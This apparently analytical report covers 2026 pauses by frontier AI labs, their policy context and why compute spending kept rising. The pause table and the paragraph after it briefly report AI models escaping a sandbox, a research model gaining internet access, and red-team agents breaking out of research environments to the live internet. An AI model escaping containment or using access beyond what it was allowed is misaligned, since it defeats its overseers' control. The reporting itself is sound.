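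### The pauses of 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, and noted that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

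Some labs did stop work for a while:

| When | Lab | What it held back | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | general release of its Mythos model | caution, by Amodei's account |
| August | OpenAI | frontier training | a model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment for testing it |
| September | OpenAI | reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, for 11 days | a research model gained limited internet access |
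| November to January | Anthropic | pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as intended) |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety during its August pause. In September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found new flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* (Asianet Newsable). It also barred internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

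Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News. Smaller research projects are continuing, and Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original start date and cannot check whether the delay happened. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented it, since a false statement in its prospectus would carry legal risk, but the company alone decides when the delay ends.

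These pauses probably delayed the frontier by days. If one of four equal firms in the race model stops for six weeks, the expected date slips by a quarter of that, about a week and a half, because the others keep working. The paused lab also catches up a little, because with compute growing fourfold a year, a training run that starts six weeks late can use about 17% more of it.

The strategic view of AI is itself an argument against a longer pause. Amodei calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He supports three bills that would tighten chip controls, and argues that America's lead over China leaves room for reasonable precautions, so on his account controls make a slowdown possible. Lifland (2026), a forecaster, replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making superintelligence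 safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause first, to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate.

The American government has shown little interest in slowing the labs. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists pushback from Trump among the obstacles, along with profit and competition with China. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't.

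### Whether spending fell

Spending did not fall with the pauses. OpenAI stopped training twice in the third quarter of 2026, but the four largest cloud companies still spent a record amount on capital investment that quarter. Anthropic's compute bill rose about 75% from the previous quarter. On 26 October, the day Anthropic filed the prospectus that disclosed its delay, Broadcom announced the $63 billion loan for more of its chips. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

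Stopping a run saves Anthropic little money, because many of its contracts also charge it for idle capacity. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic spends about $4.5 billion on compute in six weeks. If two-thirds goes to R&D, and a tenth of that to final training runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, a six-week delay frees only about $300 million of compute, which Anthropic can use for experiments or waiting customers.

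Confidence in a lab's future growth affects capital spending more than a short pause does, and the evidence on that confidence is mixed. OpenAI said it would not go public this year while it continues its safety work, which postpones one source of money. Anthropic raised a record sum after telling investors about its delay. A law that imposed long waits on every lab could have a larger effect, because labs would have less reason to buy research compute before they need it. But cloud companies could still sell much of that capacity to customers already waiting for it.
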